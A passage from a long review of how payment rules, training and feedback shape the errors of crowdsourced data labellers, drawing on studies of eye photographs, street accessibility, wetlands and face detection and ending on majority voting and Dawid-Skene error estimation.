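The payment rule also affected how long people stayed. The median session lasted about 9 minutes under per-annotation pay, 15 under per-task pay and 18 under time pay. The survey results are not broken down by payment rule, so it is unclear why the per-annotation group left earliest. Careful workers may have become uncomfortable about being paid for doubtful marks and quit, leaving more of the labelling to less scrupulous people. If so, the 41% difference in marks would reflect both a change in how individuals worked and a change in who did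 the work, and training could correct only the change in how individuals worked.

### How far the result extends

The experiment covered one unusual task on one platform, and Mao and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for others. Their limits on speed and marking probably made the biases smaller than they would be in an unrestricted job. Dips were also much more common than in a real search for planets.

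No group received extra money for accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether an accuracy bonus would have offset the bias. It also can't show how much the tutorial reduced the bias, if at all, because every paid worker took the same one. The results do show that differences between payment rules remained after the tutorial.

The advantage of time pay may not carry over to commercial labelling either. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* notes that firms that pay by the hour may still set productivity quotas. A labeller who must finish 150 images an hour to keep her job has much the same reason to rush as one paid per task.

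No direct replication appears to have been published. Mao (2015) presents the same data again in a doctoral dissertation, *Experimental Studies of Human Behavior in Social Computing Systems*, and concludes that different payment rules can produce different biases even at the same wage. In *Pay It Backward*, Ikeda and Bernstein ran a twenty-day field experiment on alternatives to the usual practice of paying for each task, such as paying in bulk after every ten tasks, or in coupons or goods. They studied how many tasks workers would complete, not whether workers mark too much or too little.

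*Task configuration impacts annotation quality and model training performance* (Bauchwitz and Cummings, 2025) reports the closest later test. Workers traced the outlines of objects in images. One group was paid per image and another per object, with the same expected earnings. Outlines that closely matched the reference were more common under per-object pay. This fits the idea that per-task pay encourages haste, since a worker paid per image earns nothing extra for taking care over a second or third object. In one comparison, models trained on the per-image group's outlines learned more slowly at first but caught up with further training.

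This result can be consistent with the star experiment, where per-annotation pay gave the lowest precision, because the two studies measured different things. Bauchwitz and Cummings measured how well an outline fitted its object, whereas Mao and colleagues measured whether there was anything there to mark. Per-annotation pay could improve fit and still lower precision if workers traced real objects carefully but also outlined a few shadows for the money.

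## Do workers paid per task report too much or too little in other studies?

Researchers often pay labellers per task, so many studies show what errors workers make under that rule. In some studies workers report too much, and in others too little. Workers who screened photographs of eyes raised too many false alarms, while workers who labelled bus stops mostly missed things that were there. Most of these studies used only one payment rule, so something other than pay could explain the errors, and in several cases another explanation fits better.

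### False alarms in photographs of eyes

Three teams asked MTurk workers to look for disease in photographs of the back of the eye. Mitry, Peto and colleagues (2015), in *Crowdsourcing as a Screening Tool to Detect Clinical Features of Glaucomatous Optic Neuropathy*, used 127 pictures of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Specialist graders had judged 54 of them abnormal. Workers saw four example images, then said whether each disc had any suspicious feature that would justify referral to a specialist. The paper gives the pay as "0.05cents" an image, probably a slip for 5 cents. Twenty workers graded each disc, and the researchers ran the job four times, twice open to any worker and twice with experienced workers only.

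In *Rapid Grading of Fundus Photographs for Diabetic Retinopathy Using Crowdsourcing*, Brady, Villanti and colleagues (2014) paid workers 10 cents an image to check 19 photographs for damage caused by diabetes, with ten workers checking each one. Two retinal surgeons supplied the correct answers. In *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images*, Mitry, Zutis and colleagues (2016) paid 5 cents an image for 84 images, but only to workers who finished them all, so the job effectively paid $4.20 for the full set. Two clinicians and two senior graders had agreed on which images showed disease.

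The table gives each study's recall and specificity (the share of healthy images that workers called healthy). The last two columns apply the signal detection model to the published rates to describe two imaginary graders with the same d′ as the workers. One is unbiased in the sense used earlier. The other, the "informed" grader, knows what share of the images are diseased and considers the two kinds of error equally bad.

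| Study | Diseased images | Recall | Specificity | Specificity if unbiased | Specificity if informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitry, Peto and colleagues | 54 of 127 | 84–89% | 36–44% | 65–66% | 78% |
| Brady and colleagues | 12 of 19 | 94% | 68% | 84% | 76% |
| Mitry, Zutis and colleagues | 60 of 84 | 87% | 71% | 80% | 62% |

Workers in all three studies over-reported by the unbiased standard, most clearly when grading optic discs. Workers called 68–75% of the discs abnormal when only 43% were. The majority of the 20 graders recognised every abnormal disc but were right about only 8–36% of the normal ones.

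Disease was common in these test sets, and a grader who expects disease should report it more readily. This could account for all the excess false alarms in the 84-image study, where workers were less ready to report disease than a grader who knew the proportion of diseased images would have been. They had some chance to learn that proportion, since 10 of the 16 practice images were diseased. In the diabetes study, the proportion of diseased images explains about half the gap between the workers' specificity and that of an unbiased grader. It can't explain the optic-disc results, because most of those discs were healthy, and a grader who knew that should have raised fewer false alarms. But the workers may have expected mostly diseased eyes because the job was medical screening.

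Caution better explains how workers labeled the optic discs. They behaved as though missing a diseased disc was two to three times as bad as flagging a healthy one, which is reasonable when the question is whether someone should see a specialist.

They may also not have known what a healthy eye looks like. Brady and colleagues found that workers mistook visible blood vessels behind the retina for disease, and only one of the six training images showed a healthy eye. Mitry, Peto and colleagues concluded that future instructions should define the range of normal eyes more clearly instead of concentrating on abnormal ones. But more instruction does not always help. Mitry, Zutis and colleagues required one group to score at least 80% on a practice test. This group raised more false alarms than an earlier group that could skip the practice, and its majority verdict was wrong on 9 of the 24 healthy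 images. The researchers suggested that the training might have biased how workers read the images, but they had recruited the groups one after another, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

Per-task pay is unlikely to have caused these false alarms. In the optic-disc and diabetes studies, answering "abnormal" took no more work than answering "normal" and paid the same. In the 84-image study, workers who called an image diseased had to draw boxes around the damage. The pay therefore gave them a reason to say "healthy", but they still leaned towards disease. Haste doesn't seem to explain the optic-disc errors either, since workers spent about as long on wrong answers as on right ones.

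Fear of rejection could still explain the false alarms. If it was the main cause, workers with a good approval record to protect might have raised more false alarms than newcomers. In the optic-disc study, experienced workers had higher specificity (a lower false-alarm rate) than the unrestricted group in the first trial and lower specificity in the second. This comparison is a weak test because almost everyone on MTurk had some record to protect.

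### Missed landmarks at bus stops

*Improving Public Transit Accessibility for Blind Riders by Crowdsourcing Bus Stop Landmark Locations* (Hara and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which MTurk workers labelled landmarks that blind passengers often use to find bus stops, such as shelters, benches and litter bins. The researchers paid $0.75 for each bundle of 14 to 16 stops, or about 5 cents a stop. Workers looked around each stop in Google's street-level photographs and clicked on any of six kinds of landmark. Three researchers had labelled the same 150 stops, in Seattle and the Washington, DC area, to provide the correct answers. The 153 workers labelled stops 3,534 times in total.

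The researchers recorded only whether a worker had reported each of the six kinds of landmark, so nobody could make more than six errors at a stop. The 21 least accurate workers missed an average of 1.5 kinds of landmark per stop and reported 0.4 that weren't there. The other 132 missed 0.7 and falsely reported 0.3.

The average stop had about 2.9 of the six kinds of landmark and lacked 3.1, so misses did not outnumber false reports simply because there was more to miss. These counts imply that the weaker workers missed roughly half of the landmarks that were there and reported about 13% of those that weren't. For the others, the figures were about 25% and 10%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 for the weaker workers and 2.0 for the rest, so the weaker workers were less able to recognise landmarks. They were also more reluctant to report them, since an unbiased worker with a d′ of 1.1 would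 miss only about 30%. The calculation is rough because workers labelled different stops, but the result matches what the threshold model predicts for a hurried worker paid per task.

Some of the reports counted as false may have described real landmarks. The researchers counted only landmarks within about 20 feet of the bus stop sign, so a worker who labelled a real pole slightly further away was marked wrong. Counting such labels as false makes the tendency to under-report look weaker than it was.

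But workers may have missed landmarks for reasons unrelated to pay. In the hardest scenes, a bus or a deep shadow hid part of the stop, or the camera was too far away. Workers could take up to two steps through the photographs to get a better view, but Hara and colleagues suspected that some had labelled only what was easy to see. Those workers may have done so because they earned the same 5 cents either way, or because they misunderstood the task. The researchers listed misunderstanding as a possible cause of the missed landmarks, along with blocked views and "simply worker apathy". Since everyone received the same rate, pay alone can't explain why 21 people missed twice as much as the others.

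### Hate speech on one screen or two

The layout of a task can also change how much people report. In an experiment described in Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), annotators classified statements as hate speech or offensive language. Their labels differed significantly depending on whether the questions appeared on one screen or two. A follow-up analysis showed that annotators became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through the task.

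The decline could mean that people grew tired and stopped looking closely, as research on motivated misreporting might suggest, or that they started out too sensitive and adjusted after seeing more of the material. Researchers can't easily tell which, because people disagree about what counts as hateful, so there are no agreed correct labels to show whether the later ones were worse. Neither analysis compared payment rules. But if layout alone can shift labels, comparing two studies with different layouts can't isolate the effect of pay, even if only one paid per task.

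### Paid workers and volunteers on the same streets

Comparing paid workers with volunteers is more useful when both groups label the same things with the same tool. Saha, Saugstad and colleagues (2019) came close to this in *Project Sidewalk*, a paper about the website of the same name, where people move through street-level photographs and label features that matter to wheelchair users, such as curb ramps, obstacles and broken pavement. They hired MTurk workers to label routes covering 44 miles of streets in Washington, DC, that volunteers had already labelled. Each worker earned $2.00 for a tutorial and two short routes, or $3.58 for a tutorial and three, however many features they labelled.

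Three researchers labelled the streets to provide the correct answers, using rules that a wheelchair user had helped refine. They checked each stretch of street for each kind of feature.

| Group | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Paid workers | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| Registered volunteers | 61.4% | 72.2% |
| Anonymous volunteers | 48.8% | 74.5% |

Every pair of groups differed statistically significantly in recall, but no pair did in precision. Taken at face value, the averages imply that paid workers made about 99 reports, right or wrong, for every 100 real features, compared with about 85 for registered volunteers and 66 for anonymous volunteers. So the workers paid per task reported the most, although the threshold model predicts that this kind of pay will make people report less.

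The paid workers don't seem to have rushed either. In the website's public trial, which covered more of the city, MTurk workers earned $4.17 a mile after their first route and could have made more money by going faster. But they averaged 1.68 miles an hour, slower than the registered volunteers' 1.93. The median paid worker also placed more labels per 100 metres than the median registered volunteer, 7.1 against 5.8. However, 28% of paid workers placed fewer than 3.75 labels per 100 metres, the minimum the researchers set as a rough sign of careful work, compared with 23% of registered volunteers.

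These results don't show that per-task pay makes people more thorough. Volunteers could leave at any time, and many anonymous ones were probably just trying out the site, while paid workers had agreed to do a job and had an approval rate to protect. The comparison on shared routes rules out differences in the streets and largely rules out differences in the tool, but it can't separate the effect of pay from the effect of recruiting different people.

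The kind of feature mattered far more than who was labelling it. When Saha and colleagues pooled all the users, they had found 69.3% of the missing curb ramps (recall), but only 20.5% of their reports were correct (precision). For surface problems, recall was 27.1% and precision 72.6%. The same people, under the same terms, over-reported missing curb ramps and overlooked most surface problems. The mistakes often came from misunderstanding the definitions, and two-thirds of the false curb-ramp labels were on driveways.

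### Paid workers and volunteers on the Louisiana coast

Gandhi, Spatharioti and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science*, found a much larger gap, this time in favour of volunteers. People looked at aerial photographs of the Louisiana coast and said whether a particular pattern of wetland loss or restoration was present. Healthy Gulf, an environmental group, had recruited volunteers and also hired MTurk workers. The MTurk workers received a flat $1.30 however many images they chose to label, so they were not paid per task.

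In the main set of images, the volunteers' majority verdict agreed with that of experts 89.6% of the time, and the paid workers' verdict 70.4% of the time. Answering "no" to every image would have scored 67.1%. These accuracy figures don't show whether the workers reported too many patterns or too few, but a second set of images suggests they reported too many. In that set, experts reviewed only the images on which workers and volunteers disagreed. The workers were wrong about 74.6% of these disputed images, and the pattern was present in only 24.1% of them. Misses could therefore account for at most 24.1% of the disputed images, which leaves at least 50.5% as false reports, more than twice as many.

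This still doesn't show that the workers used a looser criterion. When a pattern is usually absent, someone who clicks at random will make more false reports than misses because there are more chances for a false report. Gandhi and colleagues suspected that many workers had answered without looking properly. The researchers also counted tied votes as "yes", and the workers' votes were often split almost evenly.

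The groups worked at different times, and some volunteers saw a progress counter that no paid worker saw. The researchers described the comparison as retrospective and ran no significance tests. The paid workers labelled 106 images each on average, compared with 65 for volunteers without the counter, even though a flat fee gives people a reason to finish quickly. The paid workers did plenty of unpaid extra work, although much of it may have been careless.

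### Novices and a geophysicist

In *CRACKS*, 26 novices from MTurk, 8 graduate students who had worked with similar data, and one geophysicist marked faults in the same 400 geological images, so their labels can be compared by level of expertise. The researchers paid per image and added a bonus for consistency, measured by repeating some images. To keep people from leaving early, they also raised the rate by a cent after every ten images over the last 160.

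The geophysicist marked 7,636 faults and the average novice marked about 6,770, or 11% fewer, which suggests mild under-reporting by count. By area, the novices reported too much, since their marks covered about 3.6% of the image, compared with 2.5% for the geophysicist's. According to *CRACKS*, people without geological training struggle to tell one large fault from a series of small ones. A novice who drew one long line through several short faults would lower the count but could still cover more of the image.

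The novices were much surer of themselves than the geophysicist, labelling 48% of their faults as certain compared with 11%. The dataset's statistics don't show how many of the novices' marks matched real faults, so they give neither precision nor recall.

The students marked about 6,010 faults each, even fewer than the novices, apparently under the same payment terms. Expertise evidently affects how many faults people mark, but the relationship isn't simple, since the most expert person marked the most. The consistency bonus may also have mattered, because it gave workers a reason to leave out doubtful faults, which are harder to mark the same way twice than obvious ones. Its effect can't be measured, though, because everyone was eligible for it.

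### Why it is hard to isolate the effect of pay

To find out whether per-task pay changes what people report, researchers need to randomly assign similar people to different payment rules and give them the same items and tool. The eye and bus-stop studies had no comparison group under a different payment rule. Project Sidewalk and the wetland project compared paid and unpaid labellers, but people had chosen which group to join.

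Comparing the eye and bus-stop studies doesn't show that per-task pay causes false alarms in medical images and misses in street scenes, because the tasks differed in other ways. The optic-disc workers answered one question about a single picture, while the bus-stop workers had to search a scene for six kinds of object and click on each. Missing a disease also has more serious consequences than missing a litter bin. Any of these differences alone could reverse the direction of the errors.

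Even a change of pay within one study can be uninformative. Brady and colleagues raised their rate from 10 to 15 cents in a later round, but they also restricted that round to workers whom Amazon had designated as especially accurate, so it would have been unclear whether the pay or the selection caused any improvement. The most common answer among the ten graders correctly separated healthy from diseased eyes for all 19 images before the change, which left no room for improvement, and it did so again afterward.

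Random assignment gives clearer evidence. The planet experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests that per-task pay can increase false reports somewhat by encouraging haste. But *Motivation and Incentives in an Online Labor Market* (Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2019), a large experiment with online workers, found that piece rates increased output without reducing quality, even though workers could have sacrificed accuracy for speed.

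That result is good evidence that piece rates don't always make people careless. It is weaker evidence about bias, because overall quality can stay the same while the direction of the errors changes. A worker who goes from 20 misses and 10 false marks to 10 misses and 20 false marks makes 30 errors both times, but switches from reporting too little to reporting too much.

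## Does brief training or feedback correct the bias?

Training can reduce a worker's errors without changing which label she favors, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that training has corrected a bias caused by pay. Someone who labels cracks might learn what a crack looks like, which raises her d′, or ability to tell cracks from other marks. She might learn to demand more evidence before marking a crack, which moves her response criterion. Or she might conclude that the requester is checking her work, and take more care for as long as she believes it.

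### Training the worker who earns 2 cents a mark

The worker in the earlier example had a d′ of 1.5, and the 2-cent payment had lowered her threshold from 1 to 1/3. The table shows how each kind of training would change her labels if half the walls had cracks.

| What changes | d′ | Threshold | Cracks found | Sound walls marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 1/3 | 93% | 49% | 65% |
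| She learns what cracks look like | 2.5 | 1/3 | 95% | 21% | 82% |
| She learns to demand more evidence | 1.5 | 1 | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| She expects checks, which double the cost of a mistake | 1.5 | 0.6 | 86% | 34% | 72% |

Raising her d′ to 2.5 cuts her false-alarm rate from 49% to 21%, but that is still about twice the rate of an unbiased worker with the same d′, who would mark only about 11% of the sound walls. A requester could easily miss the remaining bias, because 21% is close to the 23% that an untrained worker with no payment per mark would have.

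A worker who only learns to demand more evidence has almost the same false-alarm rate as one who learns to see better, but a recall of 77% rather than 95%. An experiment therefore has to count both false alarms and misses to show which of the two the training taught.

The last row assumes that checks raise the value of being right from 4 cents to 8, so the threshold is (8 − 2)/(8 + 2), or 0.6. Raising that value further moves the threshold closer to 1, but it cannot reach 1 while marks earn money and the checks treat both kinds of error alike. A penalty for false marks alone could exactly cancel the payment's effect on the threshold. In this example, each false mark would have to cost her 4 cents on average.

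The result is similar under per-task pay. With the threshold at 5/3, the same gain in skill cuts the share of cracks she misses from 34% to 15%, but an equally skilled, unbiased worker would miss 11%.

None of the experiments below varied both the unit of pay and the training, so they provide only indirect evidence. A more direct clue is that payment groups in the star experiment still differed after everyone had taken the same tutorial.

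### Telling workers what counts

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, came closest to crossing instruction with pay. They asked 307 people to judge whether the building entrances in the same 100 photographs were barrier-free for a wheelchair user. Half of them were. One group received rules that prohibited steps, allowed a doorstep of up to 2 cm, and required a handrail on any ramp. Another group had only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help. A third group's rules left out the doorstep height limit and the handrail requirement. The instructions stayed on the screen, and nobody received practice or feedback.

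Everyone received a £4.50 base payment. Half of each group could also earn a £3 bonus for accuracy if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

Accuracy was 85.6% with the full rules, 76.8% with the incomplete rules and 74.9% with the standard. The bonus made much less difference. Overall accuracy was 80.1% with it and 78.2% without it, and the effect was statistically significant only among people with the full rules, who reached 86.7% when offered the bonus. People who could earn the bonus spent 27% longer on each image, but extra care seems to help mainly when workers know what to look for.

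Laux and colleagues also report accuracy separately for entrances with and without barriers, which shows the direction of the errors. Recall for barriers was 60% with the standard and 76% with the rules. Since half the entrances had barriers, the overall scores imply that workers wrongly reported a barrier at about 10% of the accessible entrances with the standard and 5% with the rules. These rates give a d′ of about 1.5 with the standard and 2.4 with the rules, nearly the same improvement as in the crack example.

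The bias towards "barrier-free" persisted. Workers missed 40% of the barriers under the standard and 24% under the rules, roughly twice the rates of about 22% and 12% expected from an unbiased worker with the same skill. This comparison is approximate because it uses group averages, and the breakdown by type of entrance covers slightly fewer people than the overall scores.

Pay can't explain this bias, because both answers took one click and earned the same. But the instructions greatly improved people's judgment and still left the bias in place. Practice did not clearly remove it either. Accuracy rose as people worked through the images, but mainly on the barrier-free entrances, which they were already getting right. The job took under five minutes on average, and the researchers did not retest anyone later.

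Some of the gain came from the definition itself, because one of the researchers had labelled the images using the same rules. Under those rules, an entrance with a ramp but no handrail counted as having a barrier. People with only the general standard had no way of knowing that, so answers that were wrong by the requester's definition were not necessarily wrong by their own.

### Prompts at the moment of a mistake

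*LabelAId* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a more active kind of instruction on Project Sidewalk, the street-labelling website described earlier. A model estimated whether each new label was wrong from clues such as the distance to the nearest intersection and whether the person had zoomed in. If the model predicted a mistake, a window showed a tip and let the person keep or remove the label. The window also linked to pictures of common mistakes and correct examples.

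The 34 participants had never used the site. They all earned $30 an hour, took the same five-minute tutorial and labelled the same eight routes, but only half received prompts.

| Group | Correct labels | False labels | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial only | 1,347 | 744 | 64% |
| Tutorial and prompts | 1,318 | 165 | 89% |

The researchers checked the labels participants placed but did not count the features participants missed, so the experiment measured precision but not recall. But the two groups covered the same streets and placed almost the same number of correct labels, which suggests that recall barely changed. If the prompts had only made participants more cautious, they would probably have left out many real features along with the false ones, so they must mostly have become better at telling real features from false ones.

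The improvement was mostly in curb ramps, which account for 464 of the 579 fewer false labels. One participant labelled house driveways as curb ramps until the page of common mistakes explained that they didn't count. The window that flagged labels appeared only 172 times, so removing the flagged labels can't account for the whole difference. Unless the groups differed from the start, people must also have stopped repeating their mistakes.

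A quiz given before and after the session showed no extra learning from the prompts. Scores rose by an average of 1.31 points among people who had received prompts and 1.35 among those who hadn't. There was no later session to test whether people who had received prompts would still avoid driveways after a week.

The participants earned an hourly rate, so they had no payment bias to correct, yet more than a third of the labels in the tutorial-only group were false. Someone earning 2 cents a label might respond to the same window differently, because she would lose 2 cents if she removed a doubtful label and could keep it with one click.

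Workers paid per task might resent any time the prompts add. The group with prompts took about 47 minutes to label the routes, compared with 38 for the other group. Li and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, but times varied so much within these small groups that the test could easily have missed a real slowdown.

### Better workers or better-trained workers?

Requesters often train workers before the job and admit only those who pass a test. This makes the training look more effective than it is, because the workers who would have done worst never label anything.

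Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015), in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, tested 34 combinations of task, training, screening and incentive on MTurk. For each one, 40 workers judged 50 items apiece, for a total of 68,000 judgments. In the main comparison, workers estimated the number of people in a photograph, rated the sentiment of a tweet, or picked the word that didn't belong in a list.

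One group of workers trained by studying instructions and examples, then had to get eight of ten practice items right before starting the task. The researchers don't report how long the training took. Another group had to correctly answer four of five questions on a reading passage, and a third group had to pass both tests. Half of each group could double their pay for an item by choosing the same answer as most other workers.

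Training and screening both improved accuracy. On the harder tasks, workers with neither got about 55–80% of their answers right, while those who had passed the tests got about 65–90%. The bonus helped when workers had neither training nor screening, but added little when the requester had already used one of them.

These results have a serious gap as evidence about bias. Mitra and colleagues scored each answer by whether it matched the crowd's most common answer, and separately by whether it matched an expert reference. If a payment rule had pushed all the workers in one direction, the first score would have counted their shared error as accuracy. The expert score avoids that problem, but it doesn't distinguish answers that were too high from answers that were too low.

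In a second experiment, workers who had passed both tests judged the credibility of tweets under four schemes for rewarding or reviewing answers. The bonus for matching the majority produced the most agreement with the crowd, but it did not clearly make answers more correct. When the researchers compared answers with the judgments of three librarians, the schemes did not differ significantly.

Neither experiment tested whether the trained workers stayed accurate on a later job.

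### Showing workers their mistakes

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* offers better evidence on bias under per-task pay, because its task gave workers an obvious reason to leave things out. MTurk workers drew boxes around every face in an image. There were 140 images, ten for each number of faces from one to fourteen. Within each of the job's two pay bands, workers earned no more for an image with many faces than for one with few.

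The score measured how well the box drawn around each real face matched the correct box, by dividing the area the two boxes shared by the total area they covered. A missed face scored zero, and false boxes did not affect the score.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard per-image pay | 73.7 |
| Pay for each image set in advance by its number of faces | 69.1 |
| Low base pay plus a bonus for each face correctly boxed | 59.5 |
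| Image split into jobs of up to three faces | 67.5 or 71.7 |
| Several workers adding to the same image in turn | 55.6 |
| Visible gold on one image in five | 75.5 |
| Visible gold with quality tiers, bonuses and blocking | 79.3 |

Most of the methods were meant to match pay to effort or make each job equally long, and none of these beat standard pay. When pay rose with the number of faces, workers chose the crowded, better-paid images first. This was still per-task pay, because drawing an extra box earned nothing. The researchers suspected that workers offered a low base rate did not trust the promised bonus enough to do the extra work. Workers who took turns on an image may have declared it finished too early. The score for splitting was 67.5 when the researchers took the face positions from the known answers and 71.7, not significantly below standard pay, when other workers marked the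 faces beforehand.

Visible gold was the exception. After submitting a gold image, a worker saw the correct boxes alongside her own, how many faces she had missed, how many false boxes she had drawn and how accurate each of her correct boxes was. In the most elaborate version, a banner also showed her current accuracy and quality tier. Good work earned a bonus. A worker who failed one gold image immediately got another, and she could lose access to the job after three failures in a row.

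*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports that workers found a smaller share of the faces in more crowded images, and that the most elaborate version of visible gold helped mainly on the crowded images. Per-task pay gives workers the strongest reason to skip faces in those images, so visible gold probably reduced the kind of under-reporting that this pay encourages. But crowded images are also harder in other ways, partly because their faces tend to be small. The score also ignored false boxes, so it can't show whether workers became better at spotting faces or just more willing to draw boxes.

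The researchers also tried giving workers all the gold images at the start. The average score was 75.5, the same as with regular gold. But quality fell as workers completed more images, as it did with no gold, while it held steady with regular gold. If workers had only needed to learn how to draw a good box, a lesson at the start should have lasted longer. The decline suggests that much of the benefit came from regular reminders that somebody was checking.

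Part of the improvement may have come from losing weaker workers. Many people left after a few gold images, and the elaborate version blocked some who kept failing. Each method also used a separate pool of workers, with only 24 in the standard group, while the significance tests evidently compared individual pieces of work rather than workers. A few unusually good or careless people could therefore account for the small difference between 73.7 and 75.5, but they are less likely to account for the gain to 79.3. Slower work doesn't explain that gain, since those workers averaged 168 seconds per task, compared with 183 under standard pay.

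### When feedback is only a score

A percentage score alone lacks much of what visible gold gives workers. Hijikata (2025), in *Influence of deliverable evaluation feedback and additional reward on worker's motivation*, studied this simpler kind of feedback on CrowdWorks, a Japanese crowdsourcing platform. Workers identified which of two very similar flowers appeared in each of 20 photographs. They earned a flat 50 yen (about a third of a dollar), then could do a second set of 20 for the same pay. A guide to telling the flowers apart stayed on the screen throughout.

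One group received no feedback. Another saw the percentage it had got right on the first set. A third saw this percentage and could also earn 25 yen for a score of at least 80%. The table shows the workers who scored below 80% on the first set.

| Group | First set | Second set | Share who continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 64% | 79% | 82% |
| Score shown | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Score shown and reward offered | 66% | 85% | 61% |

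Showing people their score did not measurably improve their accuracy. Those who saw it improved by 13 points, while a comparison group that got no feedback improved by 15. Practice probably helped, and people selected for a low score tend to do better next time because some of them had been unlucky.

The 85% should also be interpreted cautiously. Workers who could earn the reward scored significantly higher on the second set than the other two groups, but their improvement over the first set was not significantly larger. Only 61% of them did a second set. Hijikata suggests that some worked harder for the reward, and that others continued only if they felt confident of earning it.

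The study recorded only the share of correct answers, so it can't show whether workers had been using one flower's name too often. The workers couldn't have learned this from their feedback either, because someone who scored 65% by overusing one name would get the same message as someone who scored 65% by confusing the two flowers in both directions. The second set also came straight after the first.

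### Training as a penalty

Training can improve work even when it teaches workers nothing. *On Cost-Effective Incentive Mechanisms in Microtask Crowdsourcing* (Gao, Chen and Liu, 2013) proposes giving workers unpaid training tasks each time a check finds a bad answer, instead of training everyone at the start, so that careless work takes longer.

They tried this on 41 people, most of them engineering graduate students, who added pairs of two-digit numbers for virtual points. The sums never required carrying a digit. Each person worked under three arrangements for three minutes each:

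- With every answer checked, and no points for a wrong one, most people were highly accurate.
- With 30% of answers checked, most became very inaccurate, because unchecked mistakes still earned points. Five people stayed very accurate, apparently out of a sense of work ethic.
- With 30% of answers checked and 15 unpaid training tasks for each error found, accuracy returned to about the level of full checking.

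The median person's accuracy was more than 60 percentage points higher with the penalty than with the same checks alone. The engineering students could already add numbers like 42 and 35, so the penalty must have worked by changing their effort. At these rates, each wrong answer led to an average of four or five unpaid tasks.

The effort may also disappear quickly. If people worked through the arrangements in the order listed, as the description suggests, most became careless within minutes of the checks becoming rarer. Gao and colleagues did not test what happened after they removed the penalty. They also measured only overall accuracy, and errors in sums can't be divided into extra marks and missed features.

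In their mathematical model, a requester can obtain perfect work at an arbitrarily low cost per task. But they assume that any worker can get every answer right by trying hard enough. That is reasonable for simple sums, but workers looking for faint cracks will make mistakes however hard they try. An honest, unbiased worker with a d′ of 1.5 still gets about 23% of the walls wrong. Under the rules of the experiment, she would have to do roughly one unpaid training task for every paid one.

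### Practice examples can add a bias of their own

Workers infer from training examples how common the feature is, and this affects their criterion. That may be why workers in the eye study who had to pass a practice test raised more false alarms. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* warns of the same risk with feedback. It cites an experiment by Le and colleagues in which workers judged the relevance of items most precisely when the gold questions had an even mix of answers.

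Training on an even mix of examples with and without the feature could lead workers to mark a rare feature too often. In the earlier example with 20 cracked walls in 100, the 2-cent payment raised the worker's marks from about 12 to 28. If half the walls in her training had cracks and she expects the same on the job, she makes about 34 marks even without the payment.

A requester might use this effect against the pay bias. For workers on per-annotation pay, the gold questions could include many sound walls with crack-like stains, so that the feedback mostly corrected false marks. Workers on per-task pay would need more walls with faint, easily missed cracks. None of these experiments matched the gold questions to the payment rule in this way.

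## Can more workers or a different payment rule remove the bias?

Requesters often collect several labels for each item and combine them, which removes many careless mistakes. They can also change what they pay for, so that workers have less reason to favor one label. But either method can also strengthen a bias that the workers share.

### Majority voting

Suppose five people label each wall and the requester accepts whatever at least three of them say. If each has a 30% chance of marking a sound wall as cracked, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time:

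10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five workers make the mistake. If the pay makes workers so eager that each has a 60% chance of making it, the majority is wrong about 68% of the time. Hiring 25 people instead of five cuts the 16% error rate to about 2% but raises the 68% rate to about 85%. The same happens with the opposite mistake under per-task pay. If 60% of workers skip a faint crack, a majority of five misses it 68% of the time.

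Majority voting can fail even when the average error rate is low, because the mistakes may be concentrated on the same few items. Suppose 60 of the 80 sound walls are plain and 20 have stains that look like cracks. Workers mark a plain wall as cracked 10% of the time and a stained one 90% of the time, which averages 30%. A majority of five gets almost every plain wall right and almost every stained wall wrong, so its false-alarm rate is about 25%, and adding workers won't bring it below that.

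Pay is likely to produce errors of this kind, because it matters most when workers are in doubt, and they tend to be in doubt about the same items. In the optic-disc study, where most workers leaned towards labelling discs as diseased, the majority vote was even worse at recognising normal discs than individual workers were.

A requester who knows that workers over-report can require more than a simple majority to record a crack. In the earlier example, workers earning 2 cents a mark found 93% of cracks and marked 49% of sound walls. A simple majority of five such workers still marks 49% of sound walls. Requiring four votes cuts that to 18%, and the group still finds 96% of cracks. But these figures assume that workers err independently. If 90% of workers would mistake a stain on a sound wall for a crack, at least four of the five will mark that wall 92% of the time.

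### Estimating each worker's errors

Choosing the right number of votes requires knowing how often workers make each kind of mistake. A statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in the late 1970s estimates these error rates from the labels themselves. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reviews the method and later ones based on it.

The input is a list of who gave which label to which item. Nobody has to supply correct answers, and workers don't all have to label the same items. For the crack job, the model has three kinds of unknowns: whether each wall is really cracked, how common cracks are, and each worker's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Any of these would be easy to estimate if the others were known, so the method alternates between them:

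1. Start with a rough guess about each wall, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat that guess as the truth, and estimate how common cracks are and how often each worker marks cracked and sound walls.
3. Use those rates to calculate a new probability that each wall is cracked.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

Statisticians call step 2 the maximisation step and step 3 the expectation step. In step 3, the odds that a wall is cracked are

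[P(crack) / P(sound)] × the product, over its workers, of [P(her label if cracked) / P(her label if sound)]

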